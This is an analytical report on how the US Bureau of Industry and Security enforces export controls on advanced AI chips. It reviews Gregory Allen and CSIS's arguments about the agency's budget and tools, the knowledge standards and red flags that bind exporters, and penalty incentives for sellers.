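# Gregory Allen and CSIS on Chip Export Enforcement: What the Government Can Police and What Exporters Must Check

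## How chip export controls are enforced, and who is making the argument

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China and several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, administers these rules, decides licence applications, and investigates breaches. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Some chips still reach forbidden buyers, which raises the question of how much the seller should have found out about the customer and how much the government should have caught.

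Gregory Allen and several colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have mainly studied the government's side of that question. They argue that BIS lacks the money, staff and tools to catch many violations. If they are right, enforcement depends heavily on how carefully companies check their customers.

### From chip designer to buyer

One example is a server built around Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the chip in California, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Such manufacturers must make their own checks under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. Nvidia then classifies the chip by comparing its performance with the entries in the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and the servers that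 contain them under 4A090. The classification, the destination and the buyer's identity determine whether a sale needs a licence. The company decides whether to apply for one, and BIS rules on any application.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million to settle BIS allegations of unlicensed shipments. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff had used the wrong legal test and so treated machines assembled in South Korea as foreign-made. The law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the penalty was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the transactions.

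When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, the controls still apply after the chips are built into servers. They cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside the same foreign country. The server maker therefore has to check again whether a sale to its own customer needs a licence. It also has to screen that customer by comparing names with the Entity List (the BIS list of foreign organisations to which listed exports need a licence, usually refused), asking who owns the firm, and resolving any red flags, meaning signs that the goods may be heading for a forbidden use or user.

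Until 19 November 2026, a seller could ship advanced AI chips to a distributor in Singapore without a licence unless the buyer was on a restricted list or had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country. Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule, has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries for their risk of diversion, the movement of a legally sold item to a forbidden user or country. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. For other sales, a government official now checks the buyer before the chips leave, whereas previously the seller might have been the only one to do so.

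The distributor screens the final buyer and may be the only firm in the chain that deals with that buyer directly. A buyer can try to get past this screening with a shell company, a firm that exists to hide who is really buying. Former officials told Allen and his co-authors Emily Benson and William Reinsch, for CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, that the Russian or Chinese military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while the US government may need years to expose it. The estimate comes from interviews and concerns US technology in general, not AI chips specifically.

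Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, explains that a chip buyer that runs a data centre must now obtain a licence if it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if it took no part in the original export. The buyer must also screen the customers who rent its machines.

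After delivery, the private firms upstream can no longer track the servers unless a contract lets them audit. BIS can do an end-use check, in which an official visits to confirm that the servers are in the right place and with the right party. It can do these checks at any point in the chain, but how often depends on its staffing.

The government also punishes violations. BIS imposes civil penalties, and the Justice Department brings criminal cases, sometimes over the same conduct. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The German engineering company Bosch paid BIS about $36 million in June 2026, while the Justice Department declined to pursue charges because Bosch had reported itself and corrected the problems. A foreign distributor with no assets in the United States has less to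 fear from fines and prosecution, but BIS can put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from further legal supply.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that came under US investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, involves much of this chain. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds cite reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held back an Entity List designation for months. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November 2026. If the reports are accurate, officials chose to delay, and more inspectors would not have prevented it.

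### Country-wide controls and end-use controls

How much an exporter must find out depends heavily on the type of control. A country-wide control requires a licence to send an item to any buyer in a country, whatever the buyer does with it, so the exporter has to know what the item is and where it is going. An end-use or end-user control depends on what the item will be used for or who will finally use it. Many of these controls bind the exporter only if it has "knowledge", a legal standard that covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

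Before October 2022, the United States relied mainly on end-use and end-user controls to keep AI chips from China's military. A company could sell a leading chip to a Chinese university or cloud provider as long as the buyer was not on a restricted list and the company did not know the order was for the military. BIS conceded in 2022 that this approach had become less effective. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial technology firms to the armed forces, so sellers could no longer easily tell which orders were for a restricted use.

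Writing for CSIS, Allen, Benson and Reinsch cite researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, who examined 24 public contracts for AI-related systems from the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies. American firms had designed nearly all the chips that the researchers could identify. Allen, Benson and Reinsch think the buyers most likely hid behind academic or commercial fronts. The contracts are good evidence that the controls failed, but weaker evidence for this inference about how they failed.

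On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed a licence requirement on sales of the most advanced AI chips to anywhere in China. It also restricted the software, manufacturing equipment and components that China would need to make its own. The rule covered chips that passed two thresholds, a total processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

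Nvidia designed around the second threshold. It legally sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its flagship A100 and H100 with link speeds cut to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, as Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher recount in *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS guide to the controls of 2022 to 2024.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under control. A processing performance score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area, and a chip scoring as little as 1,600 could need a licence if its density was high enough. BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by Harithas and Schumacher's count, to stop Chinese firms from buying through a neighbour.

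Under a country-wide rule, an exporter doesn't have to find out whether a Chinese cloud company has military clients, which is the hardest thing to check. The buyer's identity still matters, because a buyer who once had to lie about how a chip would be used now has to lie about where it is going or who owns the company ordering it. Someone in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur has to detect that lie.

BIS used both types in November 2026. The licence requirement for the five diversion-prone countries turns on destination. The data-centre provision is an end-use control: an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or in another country under a US arms embargo. The agency's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*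 (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super Intelligence" replaces "AI" in its text because of an executive order.)

### Which AI chips may go to China now

Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a licence, and the November 2026 rule keeps that requirement. It also applies to chips sent to other countries if the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licence applications, but since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some chips, including the H200, case by case if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production.

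The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the newest official figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The data cover licences for Nvidia and AMD. Approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Once BIS approves a sale, the government has accepted the end user, and the seller's main remaining duty is to follow the licence terms. Intermediaries can still cause problems. According to the committee, Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

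US approval of chip sales to China has not guaranteed delivery. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China, so the remaining barrier for those chips was China's own restrictions.

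### Allen, the other authors and their texts

Allen spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then responsible for speeding up the US military's adoption of AI, and became its director of strategy and policy. Before that he worked mostly in corporate strategy, in industries including AI and semiconductors. CSIS (2022) announced his arrival that April as director of its AI Governance Project. A year later CSIS (2023) made him director of the new Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which it founded with a $5 million commitment from the software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani.

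Allen was senior adviser to the centre by December 2025 but has since left that post. The CSIS page for his podcast episode *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China* lists him as "Former Senior Adviser" and gives no later position. CSIS has named Aalok Mehta, who previously worked at Google and OpenAI, as the centre's director.

Reinsch ran the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, as under secretary of commerce in the Clinton administration. At CSIS he held the Scholl Chair in International Business, the think tank's trade programme. Benson worked on trade and technology in that programme, and Harithas, who wrote separately from Allen, was a senior fellow there.

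None of these authors speaks for CSIS, which takes no policy positions. Allen said so to a congressional commission in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) and again to the Senate in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). The main texts, in order of date, are these:

- November 2022: the CSIS report by Allen, Benson and Reinsch on the technology that BIS uses to enforce export controls, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the first China chip rule.
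- April 2023: the testimony of Allen to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, on how China develops AI for surveillance and war and how American and allied chip controls bear on it.
- 2024: CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, an essay by Allen for the next administration, which sets the aims of the October 2022 rule beside the resources of an agency with fewer than 600 employees.
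- December 2024: Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, on that month's new rules for chipmaking equipment, for the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips, and for 140 companies newly on the Entity List.
- March 2025: Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, on what the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the chips of the technology company Huawei imply for the controls.
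- December 2025: the testimony of Allen to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, on how controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have affected Chinese and American firms.

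## The argument that BIS lacks money, staff and tools

Allen, Benson and Reinsch interviewed more than 50 people for their 2022 CSIS report, including current and former officials at BIS and other agencies, executives at companies that BIS regulates, and technology experts. Nearly all of them were frustrated with the agency's technology. Allen and his coauthors blame decades of underinvestment.

BIS's main trade database held tens of billions of records. Several interviewees said an analyst could run the same search twice in a row and get different results, because parts of the system kept crashing. The agency's own data covered only direct exports from the United States, so analysts could not use it to trace goods exported legally to one country and then sent on to another. They worked mainly with Google searches and outdated versions of Microsoft Excel. Officials at other agencies said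 these tools made it hard to exchange data with BIS. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it.

Meanwhile the agency's workload was growing. BIS processed 41,446 licence applications in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021, 9.4 percent more than the year before, and it expected the October 2022 chip rules to add at least 1,600 a year. In 2021 BIS also took over the regulation of firearms exports from the State Department, but the State Department kept all the staff and money that had gone with the job.

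The shortage of analysts affects the Entity List in particular. To add a company, analysts have to document a reason, such as ties to a foreign military, study the company's technology and licensing history, and judge whether foreign suppliers would replace the American goods it lost. This takes weeks or months, and few people at BIS do it. A former official said that "thousands of entities belong on the Entity List" but were missing because nobody had the resources to do the analysis. When BIS lists a shell company, its owner can set up another. Exporters screen their customers against the list, so they miss companies that BIS hasn't added.

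### How linked records could expose a false buyer

Allen and his co-authors give the example of a supposed "tractor manufacturer" in Eastern Europe that orders American electronics. Its name isn't on the Entity List, so a name search finds nothing, but its phone number also belongs to a company that supplies engines to the Russian military. An analyst with a search engine and a spreadsheet would notice this only if they had both records and thought to compare the numbers.

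Software can make such comparisons across billions of records. BIS would first need to gather company registers, shareholder lists, customs data, court filings and procurement notices, and combine them with the government's restricted data. In a step called "entity resolution", a program would then work out which records describe the same organisation or related ones, despite different spellings, languages and date formats. The results would go into a "knowledge graph", a database of companies, people and addresses and the connections between them. In the tractor example, the shared number connects the two firms, and the program alerts an analyst.

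A shared phone number alone doesn't prove anything, since two unrelated firms might use the same office-services company. The paper therefore leaves the judgement to people. It also calls for BIS to be able to trace each alert back to its original records, so that the evidence will stand up in court. A new shell company with a new phone number, a new address and a stand-in owner would be harder to catch, because it would have few connections to find. The paper gives no results from testing the method on past smuggling cases, so it is unclear how many false buyers the method would expose.

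### The request for $44.6 million a year

Allen, Benson and Reinsch asked Congress for $25 million a year for five years to buy data, build a system to analyse it, hire specialists such as data scientists, and train staff. They based the figure on discussions with government officials and technology companies, including experts who build comparable systems for intelligence agencies. They also asked for $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement posts, or about $383,000 per post, and $1.2 million for secure rooms where staff could handle classified material. The requests total $44.6 million a year.

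The posts were necessary because better analysis creates more work for agents. When an analyst identifies a likely shell company, someone has to inspect its premises or open a criminal investigation. Even with poor tools, BIS analysts already produced more leads than the agents could follow up. One officer abroad often covered several countries or a whole region. An interviewee said that even 500 criminal investigators inside the United States would be overwhelmed. If BIS had bought the software without hiring agents, many of the additional leads would have gone uninvestigated.

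Allen (2023) repeated all of these figures in *Advanced Technology*, his September testimony to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, but softened one claim. In 2022 he and his co-authors had written that modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive, while in the testimony he promised only "significant improvements".

### Smuggling networks, intelligence agencies and the Justice Department

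The 2022 report drew heavily on Western electronics found in Russian weapons, but by 2024 Allen had evidence about AI chips themselves. In his essay for CSIS that year, he cited reporting by the technology news site The Information on at least eight networks that smuggled AI chips to China, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. He pointed out that BIS had just under $200 million a year and fewer than 600 employees to oversee trillions of dollars of trade, in which semiconductors are one of hundreds of controlled categories.

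Allen repeated the argument in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and gave more detail about the smugglers. The Information's journalists had interviewed participants in the eight networks, who showed them evidence of the deals. They also found that some smugglers, warned of an inspection, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. This could fool an inspector who announces a visit and checks only serial numbers, so BIS needs better inspections as well as more of them.

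Allen also wants the intelligence agencies to help enforce export controls. Citing declassified Central Intelligence Agency documents, he writes that they were deeply involved in this work during the Cold War, with solid results, but that their ability to do it has since greatly weakened. Intelligence could be especially useful against a new shell company with few connections in business records, because an informant or an intercepted message might reveal who is behind it.

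In his 2025 report, Allen also warned that the Justice Department could simply lose enforcement capacity. On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi signed a memo disbanding the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit, whose job was to investigate and prosecute companies for sanctions evasion and export violations. Bondi did not explain who would take over the unit's work.

Prosecutions have continued. Cadence pleaded guilty later that year. In July 2026, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The department can still bring large cases, though it might have brought more with the unit in place.

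### What Congress has given BIS since

According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*, Allen told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that BIS's budget had fallen, after inflation, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and since the China chip controls. For the agency's total budget, this is wrong if the comparison starts in fiscal 2022, the year of the invasion. Congress gave BIS $141 million that year and $191 million in each of the next three years, while consumer prices rose by only about 11 percent between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. If the comparison starts in fiscal 2023, Allen is right, because the budget stayed flat while prices rose.

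He is also closer to the truth about export controls alone. The Biden administration had asked for an extra $66 million for fiscal 2023. According to the 2022 CSIS report, $36 million of this was for a new programme to police imports of foreign technology, such as Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and $23 million would only make up for inflation since fiscal 2020, which left $7 million. If BIS did spend $36 million of its fiscal 2023 budget on the import programme, the amount left for everything else rose by about 10 percent, from $141 million to $155 million, which is slightly less than inflation up to fiscal 2025.

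The Trump administration has since asked for much larger increases. For fiscal 2026 it requested $303 million. Kessler defended the request before Congress as the largest investment in the agency's history, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Most of the increase was for enforcement, including $106 million for 226 posts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress granted much less. In the table, the fiscal 2025 figure is implied by Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and the fiscal 2026 appropriation and fiscal 2027 request come from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

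| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS funding | Change from the previous year's appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Appropriation | $191 million | None |
| 2026 | Administration's request | $303 million | +$112 million |
| 2026 | Appropriation | $235 million | +$44 million |
| 2027 | Administration's request | $450 million | +$215 million |
| 2027 | House committee's bill | $450 million | +$215 million |
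| 2027 | Senate committee's bill | $414.2 million | +$179.2 million |

The House figure for fiscal 2027 is from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The lower Senate figure is from *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) summary of the bill it released on 12 November. The final budget may differ from the committee bills. For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee proposed $211 million, and Congress settled on $235 million.

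The $44 million increase for fiscal 2026 nearly matches the $44.6 million that Allen, Benson and Reinsch had asked for, but it came more than three years later, when agents cost more. Mollenkamp reports in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* that the Commerce Department wants nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists in fiscal 2027, or about $485,000 per post. At that rate, the $18.4 million meant for 48 enforcement posts would pay for about 38.

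BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 posts in fiscal 2026, according to Kessler. The fiscal 2027 request would raise this to $301 million and 669 posts, and would increase enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. These are budgeted posts, so fewer people may be at work. Kessler told the committee that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". An agency head asking for money has a reason to stress the shortage, but Allen and his co-authors heard the same complaint in 2022.

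BIS is less certain to get better technology. Kessler listed agents, officials abroad and engineers who can assess controlled goods, but no spending on databases or analysis software. The request includes 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some of these posts could go to analysts. If the request has no money for data systems, BIS would hire far more agents than the 2022 report proposed without buying the tools meant to help them decide where to look.

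Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, Mollenkamp reports. BIS's penalties in 2025 exceeded the enforcement unit's budget. But fines come mostly from companies that the United States can reach, and a smuggler's shell company abroad may never pay one, so the revenue is a poor measure of how many chips the agents would keep from forbidden buyers.

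### How good the evidence is

Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Accrete AI paid for the 2022 CSIS report. Accrete sells data-analysis software, so it could profit if BIS followed the report's advice. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the $25 million estimate and the promised productivity gains, because technology companies were among the report's sources for both the costs and the benefits. It matters less for the accounts of crashing databases and reliance on Excel, which came from current and former officials. A 2024 Senate investigation separately reached similar findings about BIS.

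The paper estimates that analysts could become 5 to 10 times more productive, but its own numbers don't quite support this. The goal was for staff to spend 80 percent of their time on analysis rather than searching, up from 20 percent. That would give them four times as many hours for analysis, so to reach 5 or 10 times the output, they would also have to analyse each case faster.

Allen and his co-authors also write that the $44.6 million would probably be one of the best investments in US national security. They compare it with the tens of billions of dollars the United States was spending to help Ukraine destroy Russian weapons, many of which contain American parts. They do not estimate how many weapons or chips better enforcement would stop, or compare BIS with other security programmes that could use the same money. The sum is small enough that even modest benefits could justify it,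 but this is a weaker claim than theirs.

Much of their evidence also concerns ordinary electronics, which many firms sell cheaply in large volumes. The authors expect expensive goods and concentrated industries to be easier to track, and AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few designers. BIS may therefore need less money to police AI chips than to keep common components out of Russian missiles, although the same few hundred people have to do both.

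### Decisions that a larger budget would not have changed

Even if BIS is short of money, its decisions may do more damage than the shortage does. Allen has supplied some of the best evidence for this view. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024), he described the agency's "advisory opinions", letters in which BIS tells a company how the rules apply to a particular case. BIS might determine, for example, that a Chinese factory does not make advanced chips, or that a buyer poses no risk of diversion. Most of these letters are never published. BIS generally writes them alone, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments take part in debates over new rules.

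Industry sources told Allen that these letters had greatly expanded legal sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Government sources told him that BIS and the Commerce Department were much more receptive to exporters' concerns than other agencies. These sources are anonymous, and officials elsewhere in government may have their own disputes with BIS. Allen finds some support in the December 2024 rules, in which BIS invites companies to suggest equipment it could exempt. More inspectors would not help with this problem. BIS could publish the letters, or let other departments review them, at little cost.

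Slow decisions have also weakened the controls. In his 2025 CSIS report on DeepSeek, Allen writes that former officials told him the government realised by December 2022 that Nvidia's A800 and H800 were defeating the purpose of the chip rules. It restricted them ten months later. In 2024 the government's plan to control high-bandwidth memory leaked months before the rule took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. Allen blames such delays on debate between agencies, so BIS's leaders share the responsibility with the rest of the government.

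A lack of staff and tools is a good explanation for why a shell company can operate unnoticed for years, but it does not explain why officials would hold back after noticing, as they reportedly did with Megaspeed.

Allen's argument about resources therefore applies mainly to smuggling, which has not always been China's main source of advanced chips. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to October 2023, although not all of this was for AI chips. According to The Information, the A800 and H800 were so close to the original chips that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while China could buy them. Those sales were legal, so BIS could not have stopped them however many inspectors it had.

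## What exporters must check, and what makes them check

If a foreign buyer sends AI servers on to China, the original seller's legal position depends mainly on what it knew or suspected when it shipped them.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. An exporter that strongly suspects its customer is a front and chooses not to ask may therefore have "knowledge" without learning who the real buyer is. Knowledge is harder to prove against an exporter that was careless but suspected nothing.

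BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter test. It would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and added a "reasonable person" standard, under which a careless exporter could be liable for what it should have realised. The current definition includes neither change. A seller who thinks there is a 55 percent chance of diversion would have knowledge under the proposed wording, but might not under the current one.

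Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance on this standard, exporters must look for red flags in the information they receive in the normal course of business. If they find none, they can generally rely on what the customer tells them without verifying it. If they find one, they must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and then reconsider everything they know. They may ship if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise they should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

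An exporter's duty to ask questions depends on what it hears, so it might prefer to hear little. BIS therefore tells exporters not to "self-blind". For instance, they must not tell sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use, and BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company, even if the compliance office never heard about it. But a shell company with a convincing website, ordinary payment terms and a plausible data centre may raise no red flags, and the seller then has no general duty to investigate.

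### When ignorance is no defence

BIS can fine a company for an export violation even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. Allen wrote in his December 2024 report for CSIS that the controls "only apply when an exporter knowingly exports in violation of the regulations". He was discussing end-use controls on chipmaking, many of which depend on knowledge, but the statement is wrong about export controls in general. A company that ships an H200 to Shanghai without a licence breaks the rules even if its staff honestly misclassified the chip. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum in a case that, by BIS's account, involved compliance staff using the wrong legal test.

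As NYU's Compliance and Enforcement blog explains, criminal liability also requires "willfulness", which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

The seller's position is different when someone else diverts the goods. In a Los Angeles prosecution described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, shipments left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that appeared valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time. If a customer in one of those countries sends the chips on to China, the customer has made the unlicensed reexport. To penalise the original seller too, BIS would generally have to show that the seller took part or went ahead knowing of the violation. Allen's remark therefore fairly describes the seller's position in a typical smuggling case, but not in a direct export to China.

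### Who should identify forbidden buyers

Many companies would rather have the government tell them whom to avoid. "They can't just ask us to know that," an industry interviewee told Allen, Benson and Reinsch for their 2022 CSIS report. The three largely agree. They write that companies mainly want to comply with the law and make a profit, and do not usually pursue national security beyond what the law requires. They conclude that because companies base their decisions on the Entity List, private compliance cannot make up for BIS updating the list too slowly.

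The law already requires more of companies than the interviewee wanted, since a seller must resolve red flags about a customer even if that customer is not on any list. A seller may also have information that BIS lacks, because it negotiates the order, learns the delivery address and hears from the customer when a server breaks. Still, a listing has the advantage of binding every seller at once. Without one, a careful firm that turns down a doubtful order may lose it to a less careful competitor.

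How much private checks can achieve also depends on the product. By the 2022 report's test, AI servers should be easier to track than most electronics because they are expensive, large and durable, and need servicing after the sale. In July 2025, Nvidia made the related argument that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. But a buyer can do without the manufacturer's support or find another repairer. BIS lists declining routine maintenance as a red flag, so a smuggler has reason to accept the service contract and never use it.

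### Red flags for chipmaking equipment and AI chips

By December 2024 Allen was stressing what companies could do for BIS. He wrote that an agency with a few hundred employees depends largely on shaping exporters' internal compliance. He saw signs that the government was frustrated with the results. Industry sources told him that Huawei and the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American suppliers.

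The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Allen quotes, argued that suppliers were selling equipment to SMIC for older 28-nanometre chips, and that SMIC then used it to make advanced 7-nanometre ones. Many machines can do both, so a supplier can't tell from the order alone what the customer plans to make. SemiAnalysis also said some people at the suppliers may have known what SMIC was doing.

BIS added eight red flags that month. Four concern chip factories and their equipment:

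- A factory orders tools more advanced than its stated production needs.
- The final owner or user is unclear, as when a distributor with no factory orders manufacturing equipment.
- A foreign-made tool contains a chip, which may bring it under US rules.
- A building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips.

The others apply more widely. An exporter must look into doubts about whether an item had the licence it needed, and into requests to service an item that someone has altered for a more advanced use. It must also be wary of a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or that wants a product that was designed for a customer BIS has since listed.

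Allen welcomed the additions but found it "disheartening" that they had taken two years. BIS had already added five other red flags about advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2023. His complaint is fairer for the signs of a disguised buyer, such as overlapping management, which were hardly new in 2024.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers of AI chips more specific advice. It adds 11 red flags, including a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, a residential delivery address for an order too big for personal use, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. BIS also tells sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to get a certificate naming the end user. The data centre should confirm in writing that it can run the servers and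 that the end user is authorised to operate there. BIS describes a site visit by the supplier or an independent auditor as "best practice", and recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

Most of this is advice, and a company doesn't break the law just by skipping a site visit. But ignoring one of the red flags could help BIS prove knowledge. In *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard interprets the agency's May 2025 publications as preparation for more cases of this kind.

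The guidance will also lead sellers to suspect honest buyers. Many cloud companies started or expanded after October 2022 because demand for AI surged, and they would raise some of the same red flags as a smuggler's front company. If sellers had to report every such customer to BIS, its analysts would have to sort through many false alarms. The data-centre questions look more useful, because a genuine operator should be able to answer them easily.

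### What a seller stands to lose

Thorough checks cost money and can reduce sales. Allen pointed out in December 2024 that in every credible account of AI chip smuggling, the chip company had already sold the chips at full price. He concluded that the company's only financial reason to prevent smuggling was the risk of government fines. He wrote that the largest administrative penalty in BIS's history was $300 million, while China's AI chip market was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

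The $300 million figure refers to the 2023 settlement with Seagate, which had sold hard drives to Huawei. BIS called it the agency's largest "standalone" administrative penalty, meaning one without a linked criminal case. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE had agreed to pay BIS a larger penalty, $1 billion, in 2018. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty in 2026 was smaller than both.

A seller deciding whether to investigate a doubtful order would weigh the likely penalty against the profit on that order, not against the size of the Chinese market. The maximum civil penalty rises with the value of the sale, and for large transactions it is twice that value. If BIS proved violations on $2.5 billion of servers, it could seek up to $5 billion.

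Suppose a seller strongly suspects that a $100 million order is bound for China. A fine outweighs the profit when its size multiplied by the probability of paying it is greater than the profit. The table gives the break-even probability for two assumed profit margins, a thin one typical of server makers and a high one closer to a chip designer's. The smallest fine in the table is about 27 percent of the sale, the same proportion as Seagate's fine in a case involving $1.1 billion of drives.

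| Fine on a $100 million sale | Break-even probability if the profit is $10 million | Break-even probability if the profit is $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (legal maximum) | 5% | 25% |
| $100 million | 10% | 50% |
| $27 million (Seagate's proportion) | 37% | None: the fine is always smaller than the profit |

The relevant probability is the chance that BIS both discovers the diversion and proves the seller's knowledge. A seller that asks fewer questions may make its knowledge harder to prove, which is why the ban on self-blinding matters. The table supports Allen's worry about high-margin sellers if BIS settles for modest fines, but much less if it seeks the maximum.

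The calculation also assumes that refusing the order means losing the profit. But in his March 2025 report for CSIS, Allen describes Nvidia as having many customers waiting for every chip it could get made. During such a shortage, a seller could turn away a suspicious buyer and lose little money, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. The seller would again have a reason to tolerate smuggling when supply caught up with demand, or if the suspicious buyer offered more.

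Prison and export bans are deterrents too, alongside fines. Executives and brokers can be imprisoned for up to 20 years on the main export-control charge, and BIS can bar a company from exporting. The 2022 CSIS report recounts how ZTE went from healthy profits to near bankruptcy within months in 2018, after the United States cut it off from American chips. A ban on Nvidia's exports would also badly hurt American and allied customers, so Nvidia has less reason to fear one than a small distributor does.

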